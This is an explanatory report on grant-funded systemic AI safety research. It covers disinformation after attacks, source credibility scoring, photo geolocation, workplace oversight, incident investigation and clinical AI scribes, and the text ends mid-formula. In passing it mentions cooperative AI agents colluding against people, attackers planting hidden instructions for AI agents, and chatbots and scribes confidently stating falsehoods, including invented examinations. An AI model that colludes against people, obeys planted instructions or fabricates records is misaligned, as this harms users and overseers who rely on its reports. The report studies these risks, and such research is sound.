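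Hendrycks and Woodside report two objections. Agents that are good at cooperating may also be good at colluding against people, and closer connections between systems may let a failure spread faster. They answer the first objection by recommending dispositions such as helping strangers, which are of little use to a closed group of colluding agents.

Cooperative AI also fits awkwardly in the category. Teaching an agent to help strangers changes the agent, which looks more like alignment than like work on its surroundings. It makes sense as systemic safety only in relation to other AI systems or people, whose surroundings include the agent.

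### How the authors rated the problems

The roadmap's appendix rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness (how little research others are doing) and tractability (how much progress researchers can expect). The table compares the roadmap's ratings with those Hendrycks and Mazeika gave in 2022.

| Problem | List | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
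| Cybersecurity | Roadmap | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Cybersecurity | Later list | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Decision-making | Roadmap | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Decision-making | Later list | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | Later list | 3 | 3 | 1 |

Cybersecurity is the only one of the roadmap's 12 problems with top marks for both neglectedness and tractability. Under the roadmap's key, these marks mean that leading ML conferences consistently published few papers on it and that a large research effort would be highly fruitful, with some easy gains available. According to the roadmap, decision-making or neighbouring problems already received some attention, and research on decision-making was expected to make steady progress.

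Cooperative AI has the opposite profile to cybersecurity. Hendrycks and Woodside, who gave it the same marks, considered it the part of systemic safety most directly aimed at existential risk, the risk of permanently destroying humanity's potential. But they found it especially difficult at the time to do meaningful research on several agents making long series of decisions. The top mark for neglectedness is open to question, since a reader who asked about research on agents that learn alongside each other, in response to their post, cited a count of nearly 10,000 such papers in 2020 alone.

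Hendrycks and colleagues called their ratings a rough sketch and warned that neglected problems would soon be overcrowded if everyone followed the same advice. The ratings still offer a way to choose between problems, which the 2024 call lacked. However, they define importance very narrowly, because all three levels on the scale refer to catastrophes. Research that prevented many small injustices in ordinary court cases would earn no points.

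### What the authors left to others

The roadmap defines ML safety as making the adoption of ML more beneficial, with special attention to long-term risks and to unlikely events with very large consequences. In his comment for the Alignment Newsletter, Hendrycks explained that he and his coauthors had deliberately kept existential risk implicit, or written "permanent catastrophe" instead, so as not to alienate readers. They avoided the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for the same reason. He wanted more than a third of the ML research community to work on safety, and thought that interesting problems would win over more researchers than philosophical arguments.

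Every remedy in the category uses ML because Hendrycks and colleagues expected most of their readers to be technical ML researchers and picked problems that suited those readers' skills. They acknowledged that technical solutions have limits and called policy and governance work "integral to safe deployment", but left that work to others.

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* also excluded research on the social consequences of ML. It expressed strong support for work on privacy, fairness, ethics and AI policy, but concentrated on ways of making ML systems safe. A study of how to keep patients' records private would therefore count as privacy research rather than safety research, unless a leak of the records could also cause an ML system to fail or let the wrong people gain control of it.

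## Funded projects on disinformation and privacy

The institute gave two of its 20 grants to projects on personal privacy and two to projects on disinformation, which is false information that somebody spreads on purpose. It therefore treated privacy as part of safety, whereas the 2021 roadmap treated the two as separate subjects. People can be at risk even if they don't use AI themselves. For example, a stranger might work out where they took a photograph, or a crowd might attack them because of a rumour.

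### False information after attacks

Alexander Babuta, Ardi Janjeva and Sam Stockwell lead the Alan Turing Institute's project on AI-enabled disinformation that could cause public disorder after a security incident. The best-known British case began in July 2024 with the murder of three young girls in Southport. Stockwell (2026) recounts in *Riot Starter* that the public did not know who the suspect was, and that a parliamentary inquiry concluded this lack of information allowed misinformation to grow. Extremist groups used the rumours to organise anti-Muslim protests, and rioters attacked migrant communities and injured police officers.

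Stockwell identifies three points at which AI can make such a situation worse. People can use it to fabricate evidence or to incite violence, as they did after Southport with AI-generated songs urging listeners to "hunt down" groups associated with the attacker. AI can also help spread false stories through automated news sites and networks of fake accounts. Finally, a chatbot may repeat a falsehood when someone asks it what is going on. The event is too recent to be in its training data, so it searches the web and may turn false claims from popular posts into a confident answer tailored to the user.

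The false information about the suspect in the Southport case came from a website called Channel3Now. The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI’s role in fake news* reports that the site's owner set it up through a service that advertises AI-written content as a source of passive income. This is indirect evidence that AI wrote the story, and the Turing researchers claimed only that it "suggests" a role for AI-generated misinformation with little human editing.

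Later cases are clearer. After the Bondi Beach attack in Australia in December 2025, a pro-Kremlin network shared a fake image that appeared to show a survivor staging his injuries. The image received more than 10 million views. Grok, the chatbot built into the social media platform X, wrongly described a deepfake of the same attack as authentic and a genuine Metropolitan Police video of a protest as fake. During the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, it misidentified old footage from a Sudanese airport as an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase.

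Some of the harm is unintentional. After the shooting of the American activist Charlie Kirk, amateur investigators used AI to sharpen blurry FBI pictures of the suspect. The tools added details that were not in the originals and in some versions changed the shape of the face, so an innocent person who resembled the altered picture could have become a target.

The project's most likely product is *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, a report that the Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security published in February 2026. Stockwell and Janjeva wrote it with Broderick McDonald, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How the Current Conflict Is Accelerating AI-Powered Information Warfare*. Its subject and date fit the grant, but neither Stockwell's article nor the news coverage of the report mentions the grant, so the grant may not have paid for the report.

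Horton (2026) reports in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* that the researchers reviewed earlier studies, interviewed 25 experts from government, industry and universities, and simulated a security incident. They counted at least 15 major crises worldwide between July 2024 and December 2025 in which AI-related threats played a role.

That is good evidence that the problem recurs, but much weaker evidence of how much AI adds. The researchers were looking for crises that involved AI, and there is no way to know how the Southport riots would have unfolded without Channel3Now. Other figures suggest that AI's share may be modest. When a car drove into the crowd at Liverpool FC's victory parade in 2025, fake accounts produced 40% of the speculation that the suspect was an immigrant or asylum seeker, so most of it came from elsewhere. Stockwell also said,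 in Poland Insight's *AI-Driven Information Threats Have Accompanied at Least 15 Major Global Crises*, that AI tools accounted for only about 4–5% of disinformation in the European elections, and that there was no evidence of AI directly influencing the results.

However, a small share could matter more after an attack than in an election, because a riot can start the next day, while a campaign lasts for weeks and gives journalists time to correct a false story. McDonald told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that reliable reporting may take hours or days, and that AI-generated misinformation often begins to shape the story almost immediately.

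### Money, warnings and crisis plans

Many of the people who produce this material do it for money. McDonald described content farms, often in low-wage countries, whose owners have little interest in the politics of the places they write about. Angry readers click more, and advertisers pay for the clicks. The Independent cites a count of 2,089 AI-generated "news" sites in 16 languages, many of them with little or no human oversight.

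The Turing researchers therefore recommended that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, look at these incentives in its consultation on fraudulent advertising. This seems to be their most promising idea, because an advertising rule can be in place before an emergency and doesn't require anyone to decide during one which posts are true. The government's own example of acting on platforms, by contrast, requires finding fake images while they spread. An advertising rule would do nothing about networks with political motives, such as the one that shared the Bondi image.

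Most of the other recommendations are for the government and AI companies. The government would write a crisis plan for AI-related threats, with indicators to watch and severity thresholds for escalation. It would also agree with AI companies in advance on how to share data, and issue fact-checking guidance to schools, universities and the public. The companies would make their chatbots show a pop-up warning that answers about an unfolding incident are unreliable. They would also use the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to set up new channels for exchanging information about threats.

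The warning would be easy to add, but it would work only if the software recognises that a question is about a live event, and people may learn to dismiss it. Horton's account of the report includes no test of whether such warnings change what users believe.

Stockwell also sees uses for AI against disinformation. Analysts used the Social Media Analytics and Reporting Tool to trace how quickly false information spread after the Southport murders and where in the UK it was concentrated, which could help officials decide where to direct accurate information. Another tool, DebunkBot, argues with people about conspiracy theories. In a trial with 2,000 people who believed at least one such theory, a conversation with it reduced their confidence in the theory by about 20%, and some of the effects lasted two months.

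That is an impressive result for a single conversation, but it concerns theories on which plenty of evidence already exists. In the first hours after an attack, DebunkBot would have little evidence to use, so it could not have filled the vacuum the parliamentary inquiry described. The police might have done more by releasing confirmed facts sooner, although British law limits what they can reveal about a suspect before a trial.

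Ofcom published its *Crisis response protocol* (2026) four months after *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, as one of its additional online safety measures. The timing does not show that the Turing researchers influenced it. Ofcom's definition of a crisis, which the European Audiovisual Observatory quotes, requires both a serious threat to public safety in the UK and a significant increase in illegal content, or content harmful to children, on an online service. A wave of false but legal posts would not meet this definition by itself. The protocol also concerns online services, whereas the Turing researchers mainly wanted a plan for the government.

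Another new body, the National Centre for Information Defence, deals with foreign disinformation campaigns. Chatham House's *In the UK’s fight against foreign disinformation* (2026) calls the centre vital but argues that Britain must also make better use of the resources it already has. A centre for defence against hostile states will not cover everything, since the researchers found that AI-driven falsehoods in the Southport case served mainly to make money.

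### Rating the websites behind a claim

Michael Bronstein of Oxford leads the other disinformation project with Reihaneh Rabbany and Shenyang Huang, whose institutions include McGill University and Mila. According to the University of Oxford's *Towards Trustworthy AI Agents for Information Veracity*, it ran from 5 February 2025 to 5 February 2026, so at least one project started on the date in the original timetable.

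AI already persuades people better than humans do in some settings, and the team worries that someone could use AI agents to manipulate the public on a large scale. The same ability could also protect people, and the team points to studies in which AI outperformed human fact-checkers in accuracy and helpfulness. But people who rely on AI for protection need to know which system to trust. The team acknowledges a substantial risk of building models that are biased or spread misinformation themselves, and expects this risk to grow with larger and more capable models.

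It proposes an "AI Steward", an assistant that helps people judge what they read. When someone asks about a claim, a language model would search the web, sort the sources into those that support the claim and those that oppose it, and give more weight to the credible ones. Each site's credibility score would come from a map that shows website domains and the hyperlinks between them, and that changes over time.

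The scores would start from ratings of popular news sites by several nonpartisan organisations. A site's score would then depend on how accurate its evidence turned out to be and on its position in the network of links. The team calls this a virtuous circle, because better scores lead to better answers, which improve the scores. But the process can also preserve an error in the first ratings. If they undervalue a good site, the model gives its evidence less weight, and the site may have trouble earning a better score.

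The team has published the map, and *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry and colleagues, 2025) describes the software that builds it month by month from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper's acknowledgements name the grant by its title. The map for December 2024 has 45 million points and 1 billion links, which makes it the largest public dataset of its kind for misinformation research, according to the abstract. Kondrup and colleagues used it to test which signals help a program predict a site's credibility. They concluded that it is important to combine page text with the links between sites and with changes over time.

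Rating whole sites has an advantage over checking claims one by one, because it is reasonable to suspect a site that has misled its readers before, even when its latest story is too new for anyone to have checked. In a 2026 version of the paper, Kondrup and colleagues argue that existing methods either depend on scarce and costly human judgements or look only at individual claims, and so miss how misinformation spreads through linked sites.

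This could help with a site like Channel3Now, but the software removes sites that have few or no links, which keeps the map manageable but may also exclude a new site set up to profit from the news. Scoring by domain is also a problem for social media, where a single domain can host millions of users. One score for all of X would not help anyone tell an eyewitness from a bot.

*CrediBench* tests the prediction of credibility scores, which is an early step towards a Steward. An experiment with human users would be needed to show whether a Steward keeps people from being fooled. The data is free for others to build on, as the grant's terms required, so a search engine company or a fact-checking charity could try to build one. Whoever ran the service would have to keep the map up to date and defend its ratings against site owners who disagreed.

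### Working out where a photograph was taken

PRIV-LOC, led by Shoaib Ehsan, Jack Stilgoe and Michael Milford, deals with vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures. Such a model may be able to infer where someone took a photograph from what is visible in it. Before posting a picture, some people remove the coordinates their phone attached to it, but that does not protect them against a model that can infer the location from the image alone.

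When someone posts an ordinary photograph, another person can give it to a model and learn a location that the poster did not mean to disclose. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a Privacy International report that came out of the project and names the institute as its funder, lists covert surveillance, discriminatory policing and doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them) among the immediate risks. People who know about these risks might also speak less freely or stay away from political gatherings.

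In *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025), Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, including Ehsan, Stilgoe and Milford, tested how well 25 current models do this. They used four sets of images from varied environments and ran a "black-box" test, judging the models by their answers without examining their inner workings. The models included both closed systems and ones that anyone can download.

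The models did poorly on generic street-level images but reached 61% accuracy on images resembling those people post on social media. Grainge and colleagues regard this as an urgent privacy concern.

These pictures may have been easier because people like to photograph famous or distinctive places. If so, many of the correct answers behind the 61% gave away little, because a person who posts a picture of the Eiffel Tower is not hiding that they are in Paris. A picture of an ordinary street near someone's home is more sensitive, and the models were weak on street scenes. But the test dates from 2025, and newer models may be better at them.

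The team also made a public game in which people compete with AI at placing photographs. A perfect guess earns 5,000 points, and the score falls with distance according to a formula that the game by Grainge and colleagues displays:

score = 5000 × e^(−distance/1492.7)

With distance in kilometres, a guess that is 100 km off still earns about 4,700 points, and one that is 1,000 km off earns about 2,600. This suits a game that covers the whole world, but it would overstate the danger, since a stalker cannot do much with a location that is off by 100 km. Even so, knowing that a family is abroad might help a burglar.

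When the AI Security Institute announced the grants, it expected the project to develop "sociotechnical solutions" that prevent models from locating people. This is harder than measuring the problem. A company could train its model to refuse requests to locate people, but this has the same weaknesses as the other controls on models that Bernardi and colleagues discuss. It could block good uses such as disaster response, navigation and geography teaching, which Grainge and colleagues mention. Social media companies could warn users before they post a picture that reveals their location. But these companies have a conflict of interest, because they might make money from the locations they infer, as *Nowhere to Hide?* warns. A regulator may therefore have to limit what companies do with inferred locations as well as what their models will answer.

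### AI in glasses and other wearables

Mark McGill, Richard Jones and Tanaya Guha, of the universities of Glasgow and Edinburgh, lead WearAI, which examines the weaknesses that society would discover if many people wore "context-aware" devices, which use AI to interpret their surroundings. For example, someone who walks past a stranger wearing camera glasses has no choice about being recorded and may not notice the camera.

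Published results from WearAI are hard to find. The closest publication is a position paper that McGill wrote with other colleagues and posted on 6 April 2025, three days after the institute announced the grants and so too early to report the project's findings. McGill, O’Hagan and colleagues ask in *Do We Need Responsible XR?* (2025) whether researchers who study how people use computers need a set of principles for "extended reality", which includes virtual reality headsets and glasses that add digital images to the wearer's view. These principles would be modelled on "responsible AI", an existing body of work on the ethical use of AI.

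McGill and colleagues are concerned about the wearer as well as the passer-by, because AI glasses could change what the wearer perceives. A misleading post on a phone is one item among many, and the reader can look up from it. Glasses could put a false label on a real person in the street, and the wearer would have to take them off to check.

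## Funded projects on workplaces, public bodies and hazardous industries

Many employees check the output of AI systems as part of their job, and a patient or colleague may suffer if they miss an error. Five of the institute's 20 projects concern such employees and their organisations.

The projects are all based on the idea that trained staff, incident reports and investigations can catch failures that tests of a model miss. Testers can only try conditions that somebody thought of in advance, while the people who run a chemical plant or a housing office see how the software handles a faulty sensor or an unusual case. Like Dobbe, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends examining whole systems to check whether critical ones keep working when a person makes a mistake or a component fails, though such audits are still uncommon.

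### Training the people who work with AI

Gina Neff of Queen Mary University of London leads Work for AI Safety (WAIS), a project on the "sociotechnical capabilities" that workplaces need to counter systemic risks. The AI Security Institute's grant announcement described the projects by theme without matching each description to a title, but "AI risk training for union workers" most likely refers to WAIS. Unions are a sensible place to start because in Britain they can appoint safety representatives, who have a legal right to investigate hazards at work and could act on the training.

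Caitlin Bentley of King's College London leads a project with two people from robotics firms, Gordon Meadow of Seabot Maritime and David Wavell of Frontier Robotics. They are studying the skills people need to work safely with cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, as in an uncrewed boat. The institute's phrase "the impact of automation on operator skills" probably refers to this project. Automation researchers have long known that operators get out of practice when routine work is automated, but still have to take over when something goes wrong.

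Brian Sheil, Jennifer Schooling and Maya Indira Ganesh, of Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin universities, lead "Guiding the boots on the ground", a project on the public sector. It is probably the one the institute described as assessing the risks of AI in local government decisions. As a hypothetical example, a council might use a model to rank housing repair requests. The model could score well in tests and still put tenants who phone at the back of the queue, because their records are less detailed than those of tenants who use the app. A housing officer who knows the estate might notice this long before anyone at the software company.

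The announcement gives no methods, participants or findings for these three projects. Results from WAIS are not readily available, and it is unclear whether the King's and Cambridge teams have published any. That leaves open whether the training works. Researchers could test this by giving trained and untrained staff the same AI output with some planted errors and counting how many each group catches. Repeating the test some months later would help show whether any benefit lasts once the novelty of the training has worn off.

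### AI in high-hazard industries

Martin Thomson of the Health and Safety Executive's research centre and Richard Waine of Emlyn Square, a small Worcestershire firm, lead SAFEHAZ (Safe Artificial Intelligence for High Hazard Environments). These environments include refineries and chemical plants, where a single failure can kill many people. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases at these sites "process safety".

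The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) describes research funded by the institute on two pages. On one, HSE writes that it examined how AI affects process safety and systemic safety where major accidents are possible. On the other, it mentions a feasibility study on the risks and opportunities of AI in the supply chain for net-zero technologies. Both descriptions probably refer to SAFEHAZ, the only one of the 20 grants in which HSE appears, but neither page names the project or gives any findings.

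In December 2025, HSE hired Emlyn Square for a follow-up project on "cognitive resilience" among people who make safety decisions with the help of AI. According to HSE's contract notice, *ThinkSHARP* (2025), the firm would interview and survey industry professionals and help design a workshop, for £49,800 before tax. HSE awarded the contract without competition and asked for experience of co-leading SAFEHAZ. The notice does not give the source of the money. Still, the contract is a concrete sign that one of the seed grants led to further research, which was the purpose of the first phase.

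In ThinkSHARP, HSE plans to study "cognitive offloading", the habit of letting a tool do one's thinking, in major hazard and critical infrastructure industries. Experienced operators who stop working things out for themselves may lose the ability to notice when the software is wrong. Testing the model would not reveal this, because the change is in the operators. Cognitive offloading matters to all five projects.

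The contract notice lists two research methods. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which comes from the same engineering tradition as Dobbe's lessons on system safety. The analyst lists the actions that control a process and identifies when each could become dangerous. For example, software might advise an operator when to open a cooling valve. It could be dangerous if the advice never comes, comes when the valve should stay shut, or comes too late, or if the operator follows it for too long. For each case, the analyst then looks for possible causes, such as a broken sensor or a screen that hides the temperature.

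The other method is SOTEC, a framework by Carl Macrae of the University of Nottingham, who leads the institute's project on learning from AI incidents.

### How aviation and healthcare learn from failure

Macrae's grant is for developing processes to investigate and learn from "systemic AI safety incidents". Publications that credit the grant are hard to find, but his earlier work shows how he approaches the subject. Macrae (2021) argued in *From Blade Runners to Tin Kickers* that people who govern AI should learn from air crash investigators, nicknamed "tin kickers".

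After a serious air accident, a specialist body independent of the airline and the manufacturer gathers the wreckage, flight recordings and maintenance records, and interviews those involved. Under international rules, the sole purpose of its investigation is to prevent future accidents, and blame is left to others. The investigators publish their findings and recommend changes to whoever can make them, such as the airline, manufacturer or regulator. They also investigate serious near misses, because the same lessons can be learned from them.

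Aviation also depends on ordinary staff reporting smaller problems. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) notes that these reports cover the journey from loading to disembarkation, and that staff can file them confidentially, with identifying details removed. A pilot who expects punishment for admitting a mistake has good reason to keep quiet, and the next crew may repeat the mistake.

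The British government brought this approach to hospitals in England when it set up the Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch in 2017. Macrae helped create it, according to Clark in *THIS Institute appoints Professor Carl Macrae to lead research on AI*. Safety problems are harder to notice in hospitals than in airlines. A plane crash is impossible to overlook, whereas medical errors usually harm one patient at a time, and many of those patients were already ill. A pattern may appear only when someone compares reports from several hospitals.

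### What changes when AI is involved

Nottingham University Business School's *Autonomous incidents* gives four reasons why failures of AI and other autonomous systems are hard to investigate. Some of the technology is opaque, the systems can fail in unforeseen ways, an investigation needs many kinds of expertise, and responsibility for safety is spread across many organisations.

The evidence can also disappear, because a developer may update an AI model several times before investigators arrive, whereas the wreckage of an aircraft stays as it is. The repair can cause problems as well. Carnegie Mellon University lists incident response, along with retraining and data changes, among the points at which things can go wrong.

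*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators would need to explain incidents involving AI agents. It distinguishes between causes in the system itself, such as dangerous material in its training data, causes in its context, such as hidden instructions planted by an attacker, and errors in the agent's processing, such as misunderstanding a request. To tell these apart, investigators need activity logs, access to the system and its documentation, and information about the tools the agent used. Developers and the organisations that deploy agents hold most of this material, so the paper recommends what they should keep and hand over on request.

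The existing records fall well short of this. The AI Incident Database is modelled on aviation's safety databases, but its contributors gather cases from the news. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, report criticism that this limits what people can learn about how organisations deploy AI. Journalists can report that a system wrongly cut off someone's benefits, but they seldom have its logs, and they rarely cover near misses.

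*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) stresses that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk, and describes the analysis of AI incidents as still in its infancy. Anyone who sets up a reporting system has to decide, among other things, who must report, who receives the reports, whether near misses count and what happens after a report is made. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine systems in safety-critical industries on such questions. What happens after a report probably matters most to staff, who tend to stop reporting if nothing changes.

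### Macrae's framework

SOTEC names five sources of risk: structural, organisational, technological, epistemic (to do with what people know) and cultural. Macrae derived it by analysing 48 public reports on a 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The reports included official and company investigations and journalism.

One crash, however well documented, is a narrow basis for a general framework, so Macrae (2024), in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems*, applied the framework to healthcare in England. Between August 2019 and August 2021 he held 40 interviews with 35 people: 17 regulators, seven technology developers, six clinicians, three healthcare managers and two other experts, one of whom represented patients. His questions included what should happen if an AI system contributed to harming a patient. He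 used the answers to extend the framework to cover sources of resilience as well as risk.

The interviewees all had practical experience of AI in healthcare, but almost half were regulators, and the clinicians worked on developing or introducing AI. Nurses and radiographers who have to use whatever AI the hospital buys might have described different problems. The interviews also ended more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when medical AI was mostly software for reading images.

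### A hypothetical case of missed diagnoses

In 2023 and 2024, before the institute's grant, Macrae worked on investigation methods with the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health and care providers in England. Lloyd's Register Foundation and a University of York programme paid for the work. The University of York's *Autonomous incidents* describes a four-stage plan. The researchers would invent a major failure, identify the warning signs and the data that each organisation would need, simulate the whole investigation, and use the results to define who should do what in a real investigation.

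The invented failure was expected to involve medical imaging, for example AI software missing diagnoses in many patients. York's summary describes the simulated investigation as still to come, so it does not show how the case would change practice. What follows is also hypothetical.

Suppose several hospitals use the same software to mark suspicious areas on chest scans. The supplier releases an update that is more accurate on average but worse on images from one older make of scanner. In hospitals with that scanner, the software starts to miss small tumours. A radiologist also reads every scan, so each missed tumour looks like an ordinary human error.

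A radiographer notices that the software is marking fewer scans than it used to, and reports this although she knows of no patient who has been harmed. Two other hospitals send in similar reports. National investigators connect the three, obtain the supplier's logs and the earlier version of the software, and run the same scans through both versions. They find the fault with the older scanner. They also learn that nobody had told the hospitals about the update, and that radiologists had begun spending less time on scans the software left unmarked.

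The table shows how an investigator could use SOTEC to look beyond the faulty update. It illustrates Macrae's patterns with examples from the hypothetical case.

| Source of risk | Pattern | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Linked failures spread quickly, with few chances to step in | One update reaches all the hospitals at once |
| Organisational | Staff cannot see what an automated system is doing | The hospitals do not know that the software has changed |
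| Technological | A technical feature hides a hazard | A good average score conceals poor results on one scanner |
| Epistemic | Operations outpace the capacity to learn from them | Updates arrive faster than hospitals can check them |
| Cultural | Attention goes to a narrow public measure of performance | The supplier concentrates on the accuracy figure it advertises |

The hospitals call the affected patients back. The investigators recommend that the supplier test each update separately on every make of scanner and announce it in advance. They ask hospitals to run a fixed set of scans with known results before accepting an update, and the regulator to check that they do. A year later, someone has to check whether the hospitals are running the scans, because they may have changed their written procedures but not their practice.

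A model test that included the older scanner would have caught the technical fault. The supplier learned from the investigation that it needed such a test, so in this case investigation improves model testing rather than replacing it. But no test of the software alone would have shown that radiologists were hurrying over the unmarked scans.

Aviation is an imperfect guide for AI because airliners operate in a defined setting, which, as Khlaaf points out, general-purpose AI lacks. *Beyond Training* (2026) cites a view that past governance of nuclear technology, encryption and genetic engineering also offers only partial lessons for AI, but it considers aviation the most informative comparison for incident reporting.

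### Who bears the responsibility?

One objection to these projects is that when a buyer trains its staff to catch an unreliable system's errors, the staff are doing work that the developer should have done. They may also take the blame for any error they miss.

The Uber crash shows that this can happen. The company's safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Prosecutors had decided years earlier that Uber was not criminally liable. But American accident investigators criticised the company as well as the driver, saying it had assessed risks badly and done too little about drivers' tendency to stop paying attention when a car drives itself.

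The available descriptions of the five projects contain no direct reply to the objection. The closest is a general principle of health and safety law, which HSE states as "those who create risks are best placed to manage and control that risk". The law requires a risk assessment for any use of AI that affects health and safety at work, and controls to reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. An employer could not comply just by telling staff to be careful.

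The principle helps less in dividing responsibility between the employer and the developer, since both help to create the risk. HSE oversees the design and supply of workplace machinery, including machinery that contains AI, so the maker of an industrial robot has to deal with the regulator directly. Oversight is weaker when a factory uses a general-purpose chatbot to plan maintenance. The factory has to assess the risk, but it cannot inspect the model and may not hear about changes to it.

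Reporting can shift responsibility back towards developers if the reports reach someone with power over them. In the hypothetical scan case, the radiographer's report leads to new duties for the supplier. If her manager had not passed it on, the hospital would probably have told its radiologists to check scans more carefully, and the objection would have been correct. The objection applies more strongly to training alone, because developers have little reason to fix errors that other organisations' employees correct without reporting.

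It is possible to protect people who report incidents without also shielding the companies involved. *Beyond Training* takes up a proposal by Chatzipanagiotis to improve incident reporting under the EU's AI Act by separating it from liability, as aviation does, and by setting up independent investigators. After a plane crash, the safety investigators do not decide who should pay, but victims can still sue the airline.

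Britain could build on the Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations 2013, which already require employers to tell the authorities about certain accidents and near misses. HSE plans to consult the public in 2026/27 on amending the regulations and on what a digital reporting service should offer. Asking on the form whether AI was involved would let the regulator spot the same faulty product at several employers, but HSE's outline of the consultation does not mention AI.

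## Funded projects in medicine, law, finance and transport

Five of the institute's grants concern clinics, courts, investment, self-driving cars and, most likely, education. For all five, it matters whether the same fault in many places is many small problems or one large one, as when a regulator finds the same faulty software at ten employers. Published results that credit the grant are hard to find for any of the five, so the best evidence on these risks comes from other research.

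### Failures that spread and failures that repeat

If 40 hospitals buy the same scanner and it has a weak cable, some of the cables will break. The failure repeats, and the total harm is the sum of the separate cases. A failure is systemic in a stricter sense if it spreads from one institution to others through something that connects them.

A simple test for AI is whether the institutions rely on the same model, or on models with the same training data. Suppose that three neighbouring hospitals each have a 1% chance of losing their AI software on a given day. If they run unrelated systems, the chance of all three losing it at once is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If all three depend on one model and lose the software only when that model goes down, the chance is one in a hundred. The average number of hospitals without software is the same in both cases, but a hospital that loses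 its software can normally send patients to its neighbours, which doesn't help if they have lost theirs too.

The test is a little too broad. The 40 hospitals share a scanner design, but a broken cable at one does not harm the others. So it also helps to ask whether a failure in one place makes matters worse in another. Sharing a model has an advantage too, because the supplier can repair it for all its customers at once.

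The definition in AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Grants FAQ* (2024) does not require a risk to spread, so a fault that harmed patients one at a time in every hospital could still count.

### From a consultation to a treatment

Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree leads CLIO (Clinical LLM Integration and Oversight, where LLM stands for large language model). Newton's Tree provides a platform on which hospitals evaluate, run and monitor other firms' AI products, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *Haris Shuaib*. *The Intelligence Layer*, a web article about Shuaib's ideas, describes CLIO most fully, as a project to assess the language models in "ambient scribes" by monitoring several suppliers' products at NHS sites. The article is a second-hand account and expands the acronym differently from the institute, so some details may be wrong.

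An ambient scribe records a consultation, transcribes it and uses a language model to write a clinical note. Shand and Morris (2026) report in *Ambient voice technology in health care* that GP practices, outpatient clinics and emergency departments in England are adopting scribes quickly. The scribes are meant to let doctors spend less time typing and more time with patients.

An AI scribe does not choose treatments, and in a London trial led by Great Ormond Street Hospital (GOSH), clinicians checked and edited every note and letter before saving it to the patient's record. But other people act on what the notes contain, and *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries* (2026) warns that gaps in a transcript carry through to the note, the diagnosis codes and the list of orders.

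Some errors add material that was not in the consultation. Ben Jeeves, a chief clinical information officer, gives the example of a scribe recording a test result that nobody discussed. *One note in three* (2026) tested three commercial scribes on identical consultations and found a subtler kind of addition. Two of the products wrote up physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one of these calls, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note still describes the rash.

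That study involved no real patients, but in practice a doctor with a full waiting room might sign the note. A dermatologist reading the referral might then assume that a colleague had seen the rash, and judge from the description that the case could wait. If the rash was an early sign of something serious, treatment would start weeks late, although the scribe never recommended a delay. The table shows where somebody could have stopped the error.

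| Stage | Who or what could catch the error | Why it might get through |
|---|---|---|
| Before purchase | Tests on sample consultations | The samples may include no telephone calls |
| Draft note | The doctor, from memory | The invented passage reads like a normal examination |
| Saving the note | A rule that flags examinations in telephone appointments | A rule catches only errors that somebody expected |
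| After the consultation | The patient, on reading the letter | Patients may not read it or know what it should contain |
| Referral | The dermatologist, on seeing the rash | The low priority has already delayed the appointment |

The first safeguard is weak in England. In January 2026 NHS England published a registry of 19 suppliers that had certified themselves as meeting its core requirements, according to Healthwatch North Yorkshire's *AI in NHS care* (2026). Patients do catch some errors. Complaints to local Healthwatch branches that AI scribes were putting mistakes in medical records prompted Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026).

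Doctors are mostly responsible for catching an AI scribe's errors. Clinicians in *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, considered their scribe safe as long as someone reviewed each note before submitting it. The evidence for this came from clinicians auditing their own notes. The study also reports that other research found omissions to be the most common error. Omissions are hard to spot because every sentence in the note may be true. Software may miss them too, judging by the title of a companion paper to *One note in three*, "LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence".

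These errors need comparing with the ones doctors make without a scribe. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British GPs, found that they rated most scribe errors as insignificant to moderate and a minority as significant to critical. It cites American data on ordinary notes, in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake and 40% of those patients, or 8% of all readers, thought it serious. The survey suggests that scribes may do better, but the GPs could rate only the errors they had noticed.

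### What monitoring adds

A doctor sees one note at a time and cannot tell whether a strange sentence is a rare slip or part of a pattern, but monitoring can compare thousands of cases. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which Newton's Tree monitored software that reads chest X-rays. The study does not cover scribes, but its method shows what a project like CLIO could add.

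The team ran past X-rays through two commercial AI products at two NHS trusts. It planned to watch for changes in the images, in how often the AI reported each finding, and in how often staff agreed with the AI. None of these measures requires knowing the correct diagnosis, which makes them practical to run continuously.

For the AI's findings, the team first estimated how likely the software was to report a given finding in a patient of a certain age and sex. It then tested whether the odds had doubled or halved. For a doubling, each X-ray adds this amount to a running total:

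score = y × ln 2 − ln(1 + p)

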